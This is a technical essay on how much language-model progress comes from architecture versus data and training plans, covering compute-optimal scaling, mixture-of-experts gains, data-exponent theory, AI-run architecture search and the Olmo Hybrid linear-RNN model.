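D = 4.6 × 10⁴ · C^0.27

For a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, they give a model with about 50 billion parameters, trained on only 43 billion tokens of text. According to the formula, a model with about 3.2 billion parameters would reach the same loss after 180 billion tokens with 3.7 times less compute, the gain that Gundlach and colleagues report.

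The correction therefore saves compute by using over four times as much text, which lowers sample efficiency. Developers can also make this gain only once. Any network, including an LSTM, can be the wrong size for its compute budget, so the factor of 3.7 comes from the training plan rather than the Transformer.

By the same calculation, the gain grows from about 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations to 18 at 10²⁴. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) suggests that this is one reason the mistake lasted until 2022, since it made little difference until training runs became very large. Finding the mistake also required many expensive runs.

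These figures depend on Hoffmann and colleagues' published values. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected values, the gain for the 2023 budget is about 2.4 instead of 3.7. Developers also did not always follow the 2020 advice. For Gopher's budget, it would have meant training a model with about 720 billion parameters on 115 billion tokens, but DeepMind used 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

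### Better models or better data?

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments don't measure improvements in data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, which the Dwarkesh Podcast published in September 2026, Patel and Han directly compared the effects of model recipes and data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations.

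The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and each includes an optimizer and training settings as well as an architecture. The oldest text collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on the whole web and uses a trained classifier to select pages likely to improve a model. Patel and Han searched for the best model size for every combination and kept the tokenizer and the 2,048-token context length the same. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, because losses on different texts aren't comparable.

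At 10¹⁹ operations, the change in recipe from 2019 to 2025 was equivalent to multiplying compute by 3.7, and the change in data was equivalent to multiplying it by 12.0. The yearly gains were about 1.24 times for recipes and 1.51 times for data.

Patel and Han conclude that the two gains are mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. But when they measured both changes together, they found a gain of 1.57 times per year, or about 15 times over the six years. That is much less than 44, the product of the separate gains of 3.7 and 12.0. The tests of single components showed the same pattern.

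The factor of 12.0 depends heavily on the tests. The Pile, a later collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because the tests are mostly questions in ordinary English. A programming test could have ranked them differently. Tuning is another weakness, because Patel and Han adjusted mainly the learning rate, while OLMo 2 came with settings its developers had already worked out for small models. Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty in the recipe gains to be larger than their error bars.

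Data selection may also matter less in large models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to spare for useless text, while a large one can learn from a mixture of good and bad. Strict selection also leaves less text, which developers have to repeat more often. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited by Forethought, reports that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

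There is some evidence from larger models that new data still helps. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes four versions of an 80-billion-parameter mixture of experts, each trained on 2 trillion tokens, with the data, the architecture and the training settings changed in turn. The new data improved all 13 reported scores. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, although the best new collection's creators claimed a tenfold gain.

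Beren Millidge, whom Byrnes cites, argues more generally that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Companies pay experts to write training examples, and they use large models to generate training text for smaller ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also says better data may account for most of the gains. If this is right, architecture may have barely improved even in years when models improved greatly.

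### A tally of about ten

Byrnes estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and the correction to model size, come to a factor of about 10 at most, or roughly 30 per cent per year. He starts with a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts and raises it to 3 to allow for the refinements in DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. He then multiplies by less than 1.5 for SwiGLU, rotary encoding and the other small changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and by 2 for methods they left out, which gives about 9.

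This estimate is an informed guess. Byrnes writes that he is not an expert on the subject, and he raised the estimate from 3–5 to 10 after readers criticized the first version. No experiment supports the final factor of 2.

Byrnes checks the estimate against nanochat, a small open-source project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. He explains the reduction with a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for software that uses the hardware better and 8 for better data. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit, so the check shows only that a small algorithmic gain is compatible with a large fall in cost.

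People inside AI companies have given much higher figures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold per year. He said companies regularly find improvements of 1.2 or 2 times and occasionally 10 times. Byrnes calculates that this rate would imply a gain of thousands of times over seven years, even if progress had been somewhat slower at first. He suspects that the figure includes better data and counts some improvements twice. For example, adding chips can reduce the share of their capacity that a company uses from 60 to 40 per cent. If engineers then restore it to 60 per cent, they might record a 1.5-fold gain that the growth in compute already includes. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the companies don't publish most of their methods.

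### Mixtures of experts

The estimate for mixture of experts is the least well supported in these tallies. This design replaces the feedforward network in a Transformer layer with many networks of the same size or smaller, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The model can then have many more parameters without using more compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues did not test it, because it is hard to train well at small sizes, and instead used a constant gain of 2x. Forethought cites two studies to argue that this is too low and that the gain grows with compute.

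In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They chose the learning rate and other settings separately for mixtures of experts and for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. From experiments with up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, they predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² operations for a model that uses about 3 per cent of its experts at a time. Their fitted formula implies that the gain grows by about a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute.

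They then tested the prediction with two larger models, both trained on the same trillion tokens. The dense model had 6.1 billion parameters. The mixture of experts had 17.5 billion but used only 0.85 billion for each token, so it took about a seventh of the dense model's compute. The final losses differed by about 0.01, and the mixture of experts averaged slightly higher across the tests, 45.5 against 44.0.

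Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, estimate a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ operations and a more than 40-fold gain beyond 10²⁵. They extrapolated the second figure from models with at most 3.7 billion parameters. Tian and colleagues' formula gives a gain of only about 4.5 at 10²⁰. They attribute the difference partly to the larger share of inactive experts in the other study and partly to its use of the same settings at every compute budget. The lower estimate seems more reliable, because Tian and colleagues tuned their models better and ran a direct test at large scale.

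Both groups also explain why Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the advantage disappears in very large models. Clark and colleagues trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, but mixtures of experts need longer training than dense models to perform their best. Under Tian and colleagues' formulas, a mixture of experts should train on about 1.8 times as many tokens as a dense model at 10²² operations.

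If a gain of 7 replaces the factor of 2 in Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, the total gain from changes after the early Transformer rises from 2.6 to about 9. Using Krajewski and colleagues' estimate instead would raise it to more than 25.

It is less clear that mixtures of experts learn more from the same text. Tian and colleagues' mixture of experts needed as much data as the 6.1-billion-parameter dense model they compared it with, so it saved compute but no data. It looks far more sample-efficient than a dense model that uses the same compute per token. According to the corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a dense model with 0.85 billion parameters could not match one with 6.1 billion trained on a trillion tokens, however much text the smaller model processed. Anyone who reports the sample efficiency of a mixture of experts therefore has to say which dense model they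 compared it with.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted a larger data exponent for mixtures of experts (0.147) than for dense models (0.127), which would mean that mixtures of experts benefit more from additional text. But their fit has an irreducible loss of only 0.47, far below the roughly 1.8 in most studies of web text. Such a low irreducible loss changes the fitted exponents, so the difference is weak evidence of better sample efficiency.

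### What small experiments miss

Other changes have benefits that a small test can't detect. On long texts, a Transformer's stored keys and values can fill the memory long before the amount of arithmetic becomes a problem. Grouped-query attention reduces this storage by having several heads share keys and values. Tian and colleagues' dense model has 32 heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, which cuts the storage to a quarter. Multi-head latent attention, used in DeepSeek-V3, compresses the keys and values instead. YaRN adapts a model trained mostly on short texts to long ones with little extra training.

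None of these methods would do well in the experiments above, because Gundlach and colleagues used passages of 128 tokens and Patel and Han used 2,048, too short for storage to be a problem. Byrnes considers long-context methods very important but found no way to express their value as a factor. A reply to his essay, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists techniques in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, another Chinese model, that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including several long-context methods. The tally is therefore incomplete, but the list doesn't show by how much.

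Changes that keep training stable have a similar problem. In a large run, gradients can suddenly grow and ruin weeks of work, and placing the normalization steps differently can prevent this. A small model may train well without the change, so the gain measured there is close to 1. Patel and Han think research on models was valuable mainly because it made much larger amounts of compute usable, and that saving compute at a given size was secondary.

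Small experiments can also hide a gain that grows with scale. A new design usually has to compete with a Transformer that researchers have tuned for years. If the design is 1.2 times as efficient in a small test, slightly worse settings can cancel the advantage. At a larger scale, it might be several times as efficient and win despite poor tuning. Forethought concludes that such improvements become easier to discover as compute grows. Small experiments can overstate a gain too, as with the Evolved Transformer, which beat the standard model only at the smallest size. The estimated total could be too low, but that would not mean every untested technique is valuable.

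Tests at larger scale are expensive and still rare. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) added Canon layers to a Llama-style Transformer with 8 billion parameters. These layers mix each token's vector with those of the few tokens just before it, and they need little extra compute. Over a trillion tokens of training, the modified model reached the standard model's best MMLU score with about 30 per cent fewer tokens, a factor of about 1.4 in data. Each design used the better of two learning rates, and the saving showed no sign of shrinking across three model sizes. Useful improvements to the Transformer were evidently still available in 2026, but this one is about as large as the gain from rotary encoding. A hundredfold gain in data efficiency would take more than a dozen improvements of that size, all fully independent.

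## Why might another gain of that size be hard to find?

There are at least five reasons to expect that the gain from LSTMs to Transformers will be hard to repeat, but none makes a successor impossible. The most restrictive is a theory that the statistics of text, not the architecture, determine how fast loss falls with more data. If it holds for every architecture, a successor could still reduce the training data needed by a large fixed proportion, but that proportion wouldn't grow with scale. The Transformer's head start in tuning, software and chips, and the cost of testing designs at large scale, only make a successor more expensive to find. The Transformer also has no obvious flaw left to remove, and years of searching have found little, but both facts reflect only what people have tried so far.

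### Two limits removed at once

The Transformer removed two severe limits of the LSTM at once, step-by-step training and a fixed-size memory. Developers can't repeat either gain, because attention already gives a model access to every earlier token in its context and training already uses chips fairly well. In Byrnes's example, a company uses 40 to 60 per cent of its chips' capacity, so perfect use would speed up training by only 1.7 to 2.5 times.

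The Transformer has known weaknesses, such as the compute that attention needs on long texts and its difficulty tracking a changing state. Nobody has shown how much better a model without these weaknesses would predict ordinary text. But the same was true of the LSTM. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected in 2014 that a fixed-size memory was a bottleneck, and the value of removing it became clear only after others had built large models without it.

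A large gain also doesn't require the Transformer to have an obvious flaw. According to the corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, only about 0.16 of Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 is reducible. Halving that part would lower the loss only to about 1.9, but a standard Transformer would need nearly 50 times as much compute to get there.

### Experiments on the data exponent

If two architectures have the same data exponent, the better one saves the same proportion of the data at every scale. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained LSTMs and Recurrent Highway Networks on between 0.1 and 40 per cent of a billion-word dataset and looked for the best model size for each amount of text. Both architectures had an exponent of 0.0656, to within 1 per cent. Doubling the LSTM's layers from two to four made it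 about 1.5 per cent less accurate but did not change the exponent.

Two speech-recognition systems, one with attention and one without, also shared an exponent, 0.299. The exponent depended far more on the task than on the architecture. At these exponents, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data in speech recognition and 39,000 times as much in language modelling. The language figure is too high, because Hestness and colleagues did not subtract an irreducible loss from their language results. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that this omission can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

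Hestness and colleagues concluded that better architectures shift the curve without making it steeper. But their language models were all recurrent, so they had not tested the most important change, the Transformer, which had appeared six months before their paper.

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, came closer to testing it. They trained three translation models of about 300 million parameters each on up to 512 million English–German sentence pairs. One was a standard Transformer with an encoder and a decoder, one was a decoder-only Transformer, and one combined a Transformer encoder with an LSTM decoder. They fitted the formula

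L(D) = A·(1/D + K)^p

Here D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, K reflects the model's limited capacity, and A is a constant. A single exponent, p = 0.285, fitted all three models. The hybrid's A was 2 per cent higher than the standard Transformer's, so the hybrid needed about 8 per cent more data to reach the same loss when data was the limiting factor.

Filtering the data or adding random errors hardly changed the exponent either, but replacing the English sentences with machine translations of the German ones lowered it from about 0.27 to 0.20. These results suggest that the exponent depends on some properties of the data, but they are weaker evidence that architecture doesn't matter. The hybrid kept the Transformer's encoder, and with it attention across the source sentence. The fitted values of K also imply that model capacity becomes the main limit beyond 9 to 18 million sentence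 pairs, so the largest datasets are of little use for estimating p. Bansal and colleagues warn that very different architectures might not follow the pattern.

### Deriving the exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer an explanation for a shared exponent. They begin with how far back in a text a model can learn to look. A token is correlated with later tokens, but the correlation weakens with distance. At a distance of n tokens, it is roughly proportional to n^(−c), where c is a property of the text. A training set of D tokens shows this correlation with a sampling error of about D^(−1/2), so the model can detect it only where n^(−c) is larger than D^(−1/2). The greatest useful distance is therefore

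n\* ≈ D^(1/(2c))

The next step is to work out how much a longer context helps. A perfect model that could look back only n tokens would have a loss above the irreducible loss E, and the excess shrinks roughly as n^(−h), where h is another property of the text. Cagnetta and colleagues then assume that a network quickly learns to make good use of everything within the distance n\*. What remains of its reducible loss comes from the context it can't yet use:

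L(D) − E ≈ (n\*)^(−h) = D^(−h/(2c))

The data exponent is h/(2c), and nothing in it refers to the network.

They measured c by counting pairs of tokens and h from the losses of trained models at different context lengths. For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by AI, c was 0.88 and h was 0.325, which gives an exponent of 0.185. At these values, ten times as much text would extend the useful distance 3.7-fold and lower the reducible loss by about 35 per cent. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. The learning curves of Transformers trained on each collection matched the predictions within the margins of error over most of the range tested, although the researchers had not fitted the formula to those curves. The estimates of h were also consistent across architectures, including Mamba, which has no attention.

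This is good evidence at short distances. The useful distance in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models can read more than 100,000. In WikiText, the correlations decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent could change too.

Other theories also start from the data. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) argues that the way vocabulary grows in longer texts implies a power law in their entropy, which in turn implies scaling laws. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derives an exponent of a/(1 + a) for a very simple learner, where a describes how quickly frequency falls from the most common items to the rarest. Its author calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning.

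Barkeshli and colleagues found a counterexample to the idea that scaling laws need a power law in the data. They trained small Transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 random links. Nothing in this data follows a power law, but the loss still followed one. A program that counted how often each step followed each point would eventually have an exponent of 1, while the Transformers averaged about 0.75, so the learner limited the exponent here rather than the data. Counting would work badly on real text, but the result shows that a Transformer's exponent isn't always the best possible one.

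Cagnetta and colleagues also suggest that an undiscovered class of architectures might have larger exponents on real text. Their assumption of fast learning within the useful distance depends on the architecture, and they expect shallow networks to violate it and do worse. They point to an artificial language with a nested structure, where convolutional networks did better than Transformers because they apply what they learn at one position to all the others.

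### What a fixed data exponent would rule out

Even if no architecture can improve the data exponent, a successor could save a great deal of data by lowering the constant. With the TinyStories exponent of 0.185, halving the constant would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 42 at every scale.

The compute exponent could still increase even if the data exponent does not, because it also depends on how loss falls with parameters. The formula is γ = αβ/(α + β), where γ is the compute exponent, α the parameter exponent and β the data exponent. If α rises from 0.348 to 0.5 while β stays at its corrected value of 0.366, γ rises from 0.178 to 0.211, and the compute-equivalent gain grows by a factor of about 1.4 with each tenfold increase in compute.

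Barkeshli and colleagues report a change of about this size. In their two-layer Transformers, α rose from roughly 0.35 to 0.5 when they used a different rule for setting starting values and learning rates as the network gets wider. They call the result preliminary, and the two sets of experiments also differed in context length and in the amount of text per training step.

The same reasoning could explain why the Transformer's compute advantage over LSTMs grew with scale even though Bansal and colleagues found no difference in the data exponent. Both results would be right if the Transformer mainly made better use of additional parameters. A fixed data exponent would therefore allow another compute gain like the Transformer's, but it would rule out data savings that keep growing.

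### Tuning, software and chips

A new architecture also has to compete with years of work on the old one. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better. The Transformer benefited in this way, since it ran faster on GPUs than the equally good LSTM translator RNMT+. Chipmakers have since designed chips for the Transformer, such as Nvidia's H100, which has a feature called the Transformer Engine.

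Tuning adds to the Transformer's advantage. Bansal and colleagues, for example, chose their training settings for a Transformer and matched the other models to them as closely as possible. Investment has also followed the established approach. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads the start-up Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that companies like scaling because it is a low-risk way to invest. He said that "scaling sucked out all the air in the room" and everyone began doing the same thing.

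Incumbency is a serious obstacle to a gain of 1.5 times but a small one to a gain of 50 times. The LSTM was the incumbent in 2017, with twenty years of work behind it, and the Transformer still overtook it on ordinary GPUs. Inventors can also design for existing chips, as they did with linear RNNs. If a new architecture needs a tenth of the operations but performs them at a third of the speed, it still trains more than three times faster. An architecture that needed entirely new chips would face a longer delay and cost much more.

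### Gains that appear only at scale

When poor tuning hides a better exponent, the advantage can remain hidden until models are trained with far more compute. Suppose a new design has a compute exponent of 0.10, against 0.08 for the Transformer, but is only half as efficient at 10¹⁸ operations. It would match the Transformer's efficiency at about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations and reach a tenfold advantage only at about 3 × 10²⁴.

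A big company can afford one larger test, but testing many designs is expensive. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and costs $2.50 an hour, a run of 10²² operations costs about $17,000 and one of 10²⁴ costs about $1.7 million. Trying 1,000 designs at 10²² operations, with ten combinations of settings for each, would cost about $170 million.

Sutskever argues that researchers don't need the largest computers to prove an idea. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, used two GPUs, and he says no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the Transformer became standard only after it had kept working as compute increased, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a small company with 50 ideas would recognize the next Transformer. Sutskever answered that his company had enough compute to convince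 itself and others, but he didn't explain how it would choose among ideas.

Forethought argues that such gains get easier to notice as compute grows. If nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026, even a very bad implementation would then stand out, because it might be 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times better. These numbers depend on extrapolating the LSTM's scaling, but the argument holds for any advantage that grows quickly with compute. New kinds of algorithm that have no benefit at today's scale could also become worthwhile with larger budgets.

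This explanation conflicts with the idea that data determines the exponents. If all architectures improved at the same rate, the best design in a small test would also be the best in a large one. Hestness and colleagues drew this conclusion and recommended searching for architectures on small datasets. The more the exponents depend on data alone, the less likely small tests are to have missed a large gain.

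### What failed searches can show

Since 2017, researchers have found many improvements of less than a factor of two and few larger ones, which could mean that little is left to find. The same inference would have been wrong in 2016, when searches limited to recurrent cells were finding nothing clearly better than the LSTM for language. Today's evidence is somewhat stronger because far more people have searched and tried designs with and without attention.

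Large advances may also be too rare for a gap of nine years to mean much. Hestness and colleagues wrote that progress in architecture often depends on "unreliable epiphany". Twenty years separated the LSTM from the Transformer. If advances of that kind came at random, once every twenty years on average, the chance of seeing none in nine years would be 64 per cent. One interval is very little evidence for an average, so this figure is only an illustration.

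The published record may also be incomplete. When Patel asked how models could learn more like people, Sutskever said he had many opinions, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely" and this was one of them. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guesses that his company has no great ideas that its rivals lack and that secrecy conveniently hides this. Neither view comes with evidence. A secret architecture that made products much better would probably attract imitators, and Sutskever expects rivals to start searching once they see that something different is possible. An architecture that only reduced the compute needed for training would be easier to hide, since outsiders rarely know how much a company uses.

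Sutskever argues more broadly that research drove progress from 2012 until about 2020, that scaling then took over for five years, and that the field is now returning to research with much bigger computers. His reasons are that pretraining data is finite and that models generalize much worse than people. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. He named no architecture and described no experiment, and his company depends on his being right. If he is right, more people will look for new designs, which makes a discovery more likely but doesn't show that a better design exists.

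### AI systems as architecture researchers

AI systems now do some of the searching, which could lower its cost. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks, including pretraining language models. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent carried them out. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt was the baseline.

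Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as this baseline, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Quality matters more than efficiency for finding a new architecture.

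The winning ideas were not very original either. Jaffe and Sherburn used another model to classify 540 final submissions by how much they departed from published work. None of these, and none of about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient runs, contained a major component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't produce one either. They tuned a known method or combined published ones in 92 per cent of their submissions, and modified a component in the other 8 per cent. The tasks may have been too short for invention. The Transformer might not have counted as an invention by this standard, since attention was already three years old and the Transformer mostly rearranged and modified known parts.

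Architecture research suits AI systems in one respect, because the loss gives them a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by half or more, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. But Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, while the best human researchers first measured how much results varied between starting points and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Without this step, researchers or AI systems can easily mistake a lucky result for a better architecture.

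TasteVal also doesn't measure skill at choosing which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for a human researcher. Judging safety proposals differs from judging architectures, but both require guessing an idea's value before anyone has tested it.

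Some experiments have used AI systems to search for architectures. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) used 3,106 experiments under four conditions to separate the effect of changing the architecture from that of tuning its settings. All 41 innovations the agent discovered transferred between models of molecules and models of language, but this does not show that they would work at a larger scale.

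*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a team of 16 AI researchers that had 80 rounds to improve on GDN2, a recent linear RNN, using models with about 150 million parameters. The best candidate was then tested again at 1.3 billion parameters. At each size, every model had the same training compute, so a design that used more operations per token had to learn from less text. This prevents a design from winning just by using more compute, but it favours compute efficiency over sample efficiency. The search was also limited to linear attention. Because only the best design at 150 million parameters reached the larger test, the search would have eliminated an architecture that was worse at that size but better at a larger one.

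## Do the newest alternatives learn from less data?

Hybrid models, which mix attention with modern recurrent layers, learn from less data than Transformers. In the largest close comparison, a hybrid matched a Transformer's loss with 35 per cent fewer tokens. Looped Transformers and models that gain layers during training mainly save compute, and so far they have saved less than half of it when all the text is new. These gains are useful but much smaller than the gap between LSTMs and Transformers, which was roughly 8 to 30 times in small experiments.

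### How a linear RNN updates its memory

A linear RNN carries a fixed-size memory forward, as an LSTM does, but it can process all the tokens of a training text at once. Merrill and colleagues built their model, Olmo Hybrid, with a linear RNN called Gated DeltaNet. Each of its layers has 30 heads, and each head's memory is a matrix S of 192 × 96 numbers. For every token, the head computes a query q, a key k and a value v, as attention does, plus two numbers between 0 and 1, α and β. It then updates its memory and produces an output y:

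S_t = α_t·S_{t−1}·(I − 2β_t·k_t·k_tᵀ) + v_t·k_tᵀ

y_t = S_t·q_t

The key has length 1 and works like an address. I is the identity matrix, so multiplying S by it changes nothing. The term with β removes some or all of what the memory holds at that address, the term v·kᵀ writes the new value there, and α makes the whole memory fade. Multiplying S by a query returns the value stored under the matching key.

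Suppose the memory holds only two numbers, nothing fades (α = 1), and β is 0.5, so the head erases an address completely before writing to it. The key (1, 0) stands for the dog's location and (0, 1) for the cat's, and each place is represented by a number.

| Key | New value | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | (4, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 3 | (4, 3) |
| (1, 0) | 7 | (7, 3) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | (6.04, 1.72) |

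At the third step, the dog moves and 7 replaces 4. A simpler linear RNN that only adds new values would now hold their sum, 11. The fourth key overlaps with both the dog's and the cat's, because keys of two numbers allow only two fully separate addresses. Writing with it changes the dog's stored location from 7 to 6.04 and the cat's from 3 to 1.72. A head in Olmo Hybrid has 96 separate addresses, and once those are used, new entries must disturb old ones.

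Training can run in parallel because the update is linear in S. It has the form S_t = S_{t−1}·M_t + U_t, where M and U depend on the current token's input to the layer but not on the memory. Two updates in a row therefore combine into one of the same form:

S_{t+1} = S_{t−1}·(M_t·M_{t+1}) + (U_t·M_{t+1} + U_{t+1})

This lets the hardware combine updates in pairs, as Danieli and colleagues did with their linear approximations, instead of applying them one at a time. An LSTM's own updates don't combine this way because its gates depend on the previous hidden state. In early speed tests, Olmo Hybrid trained slightly faster than Olmo 3 7B, the Transformer it was modelled on.

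### Tracking and recall

The factor of 2 in front of β is a recent addition that lets a head reverse what is stored at an address, not just erase it. When β is close to 1, the key (1, −1)/√2 turns the update into a swap, so a memory of (7, 3) becomes (3, 7). A head that can swap entries can follow cups as they are shuffled, the kind of changing state that Transformers have trouble tracking.

Merrill and colleagues tested this with short pieces of computer code. In the tracking task, the code repeatedly reassigns five variables and the model must give the final value of one. In the recall task, the model must look up one entry in a list of zeros and ones. The third task combines the two: the model must track a variable to know which entry to look up. The table gives each model's accuracy in its best training run, with 128 updates or list entries.

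| Model | Tracking | Recall | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Transformer | 23% | 96% | 54% |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 100% | 68% | 64% |
| Hybrid | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hybrid without swaps | 36% | 100% | 57% |

The recurrent model's 68 per cent results from its bounded memory, the same limit that Jelassi and colleagues proved for copying. The problem also appears in full-sized models. Merrill and colleagues report scores on RULER, which tests whether a model can find and use information in a long text. Falcon Mamba, a seven-billion-parameter model without attention, scored 68 per cent at 4,000 tokens and 5 per cent at 32,000. Olmo Hybrid scored 93 and 86 per cent at the same lengths. The two models were trained on different data, but each was trained on about 6 trillion tokens.

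A few attention layers are evidently enough to restore recall. In Merrill and colleagues' small experiments, one attention layer for every three recurrent layers gave the best results overall. Spreading the attention layers evenly through the network worked better than grouping them in the middle.

### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

Olmo Hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters, compared with 6.8 billion for Olmo 3 7B, and Merrill and colleagues trained it on up to 6 trillion tokens. They replaced the three quarters of Olmo 3's layers whose attention reaches back only 4,096 tokens and kept the rest, which use full attention. The hybrid matched Olmo 3 with 35 per cent fewer training tokens on web text and 49 per cent fewer on MMLU, and it reached Olmo 3's final scores on six other tests with 19 to 58 per cent fewer.

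Some of this gain may not come from the architecture. The hybrid was trained on an improved data mixture prepared for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and its learning rate followed a different schedule. Preliminary runs on the older mixture showed similar trends early in training, so the data is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but the researchers did not repeat the full run. The hybrid also had fewer sudden jumps in the gradient, so part of the saving may come from smoother training.

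The same team removed these differences in smaller experiments, training Transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters with the same data and optimizer settings. They fitted the usual scaling law with both exponents fixed at 0.22. The data constant B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the Transformer, so the Transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens to reach the same loss if everything else in the formula were equal. But the same fit gives the hybrid a higher irreducible loss, 1.58 against 1.55, which cancels its advantage in B once the dataset is large enough. For 7 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, the fit predicts almost the same loss for both architectures.

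When the exponents can vary, the fit agrees better with the large runs. It predicts losses of 2.14 for Olmo Hybrid and 2.16 for Olmo 3 7B, and the measured losses were 2.14 and 2.17. Using this fit, Merrill and colleagues project that the saving in tokens grows from 1.3 times at one billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. The 95 per cent interval at 70 billion runs from 0.71 to 5.81, so the projection is compatible with no saving. The direct comparison at seven billion parameters is better evidence than either fit.

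### Why might the hybrid need fewer tokens?

Merrill and colleagues suggest that the hybrid learns faster because it can represent more kinds of computation. In their theory, predicting text consists of many separate tasks, some common and some rare, and a model learns each task after seeing enough examples of it. If an architecture can represent a task exactly, a small part of the network can learn the general rule. Otherwise, the model has to memorize many cases, which takes more examples. A more expressive architecture would then have a smaller constant B but the same exponent, because the exponent depends on how common the tasks are.

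One of their own experiments counts against this explanation. Without swaps, the hybrid failed the tracking task but predicted text just as well. At one billion parameters, its average score on mathematics, code and question answering was 0.667 bits per byte, against 0.669 for the version with swaps and 0.682 for the Transformer (lower is better). The ability to track a shuffled state evidently doesn't explain the hybrid's advantage over the Transformer. Gated DeltaNet may still have other advantages in expressiveness, but nobody has identified which one matters for ordinary text.

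### What survived later training

After the main training run, Olmo Hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 7B in mathematics and multiple-choice questions but lower in programming (17.1 against 19.6) and open-ended questions (66.8 against 68.5). A further training stage on selected data put it ahead in all five groups of tests. It remained slightly behind on two tests that had not been used in developing Olmo 3, one in programming and one in mathematics.

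The hybrid's biggest gain was on long texts. It scored 85.0 on RULER at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3. But the two models had been adapted to long texts by different methods. With the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so less than half of the 14-point gain came from the architecture. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored about three points higher than the hybrid.

Merrill and colleagues then applied most of Olmo 3's post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The first stage trains the model to write out long chains of reasoning. Later stages train it to answer directly and make better answers more likely.

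| Test | Olmo 3, after reasoning stage | Hybrid, after reasoning stage | Olmo 3, after last stage | Hybrid, after last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 | 80.5 | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 69.3 | 57.3 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 93.8 | 79.6 | 72.9 |
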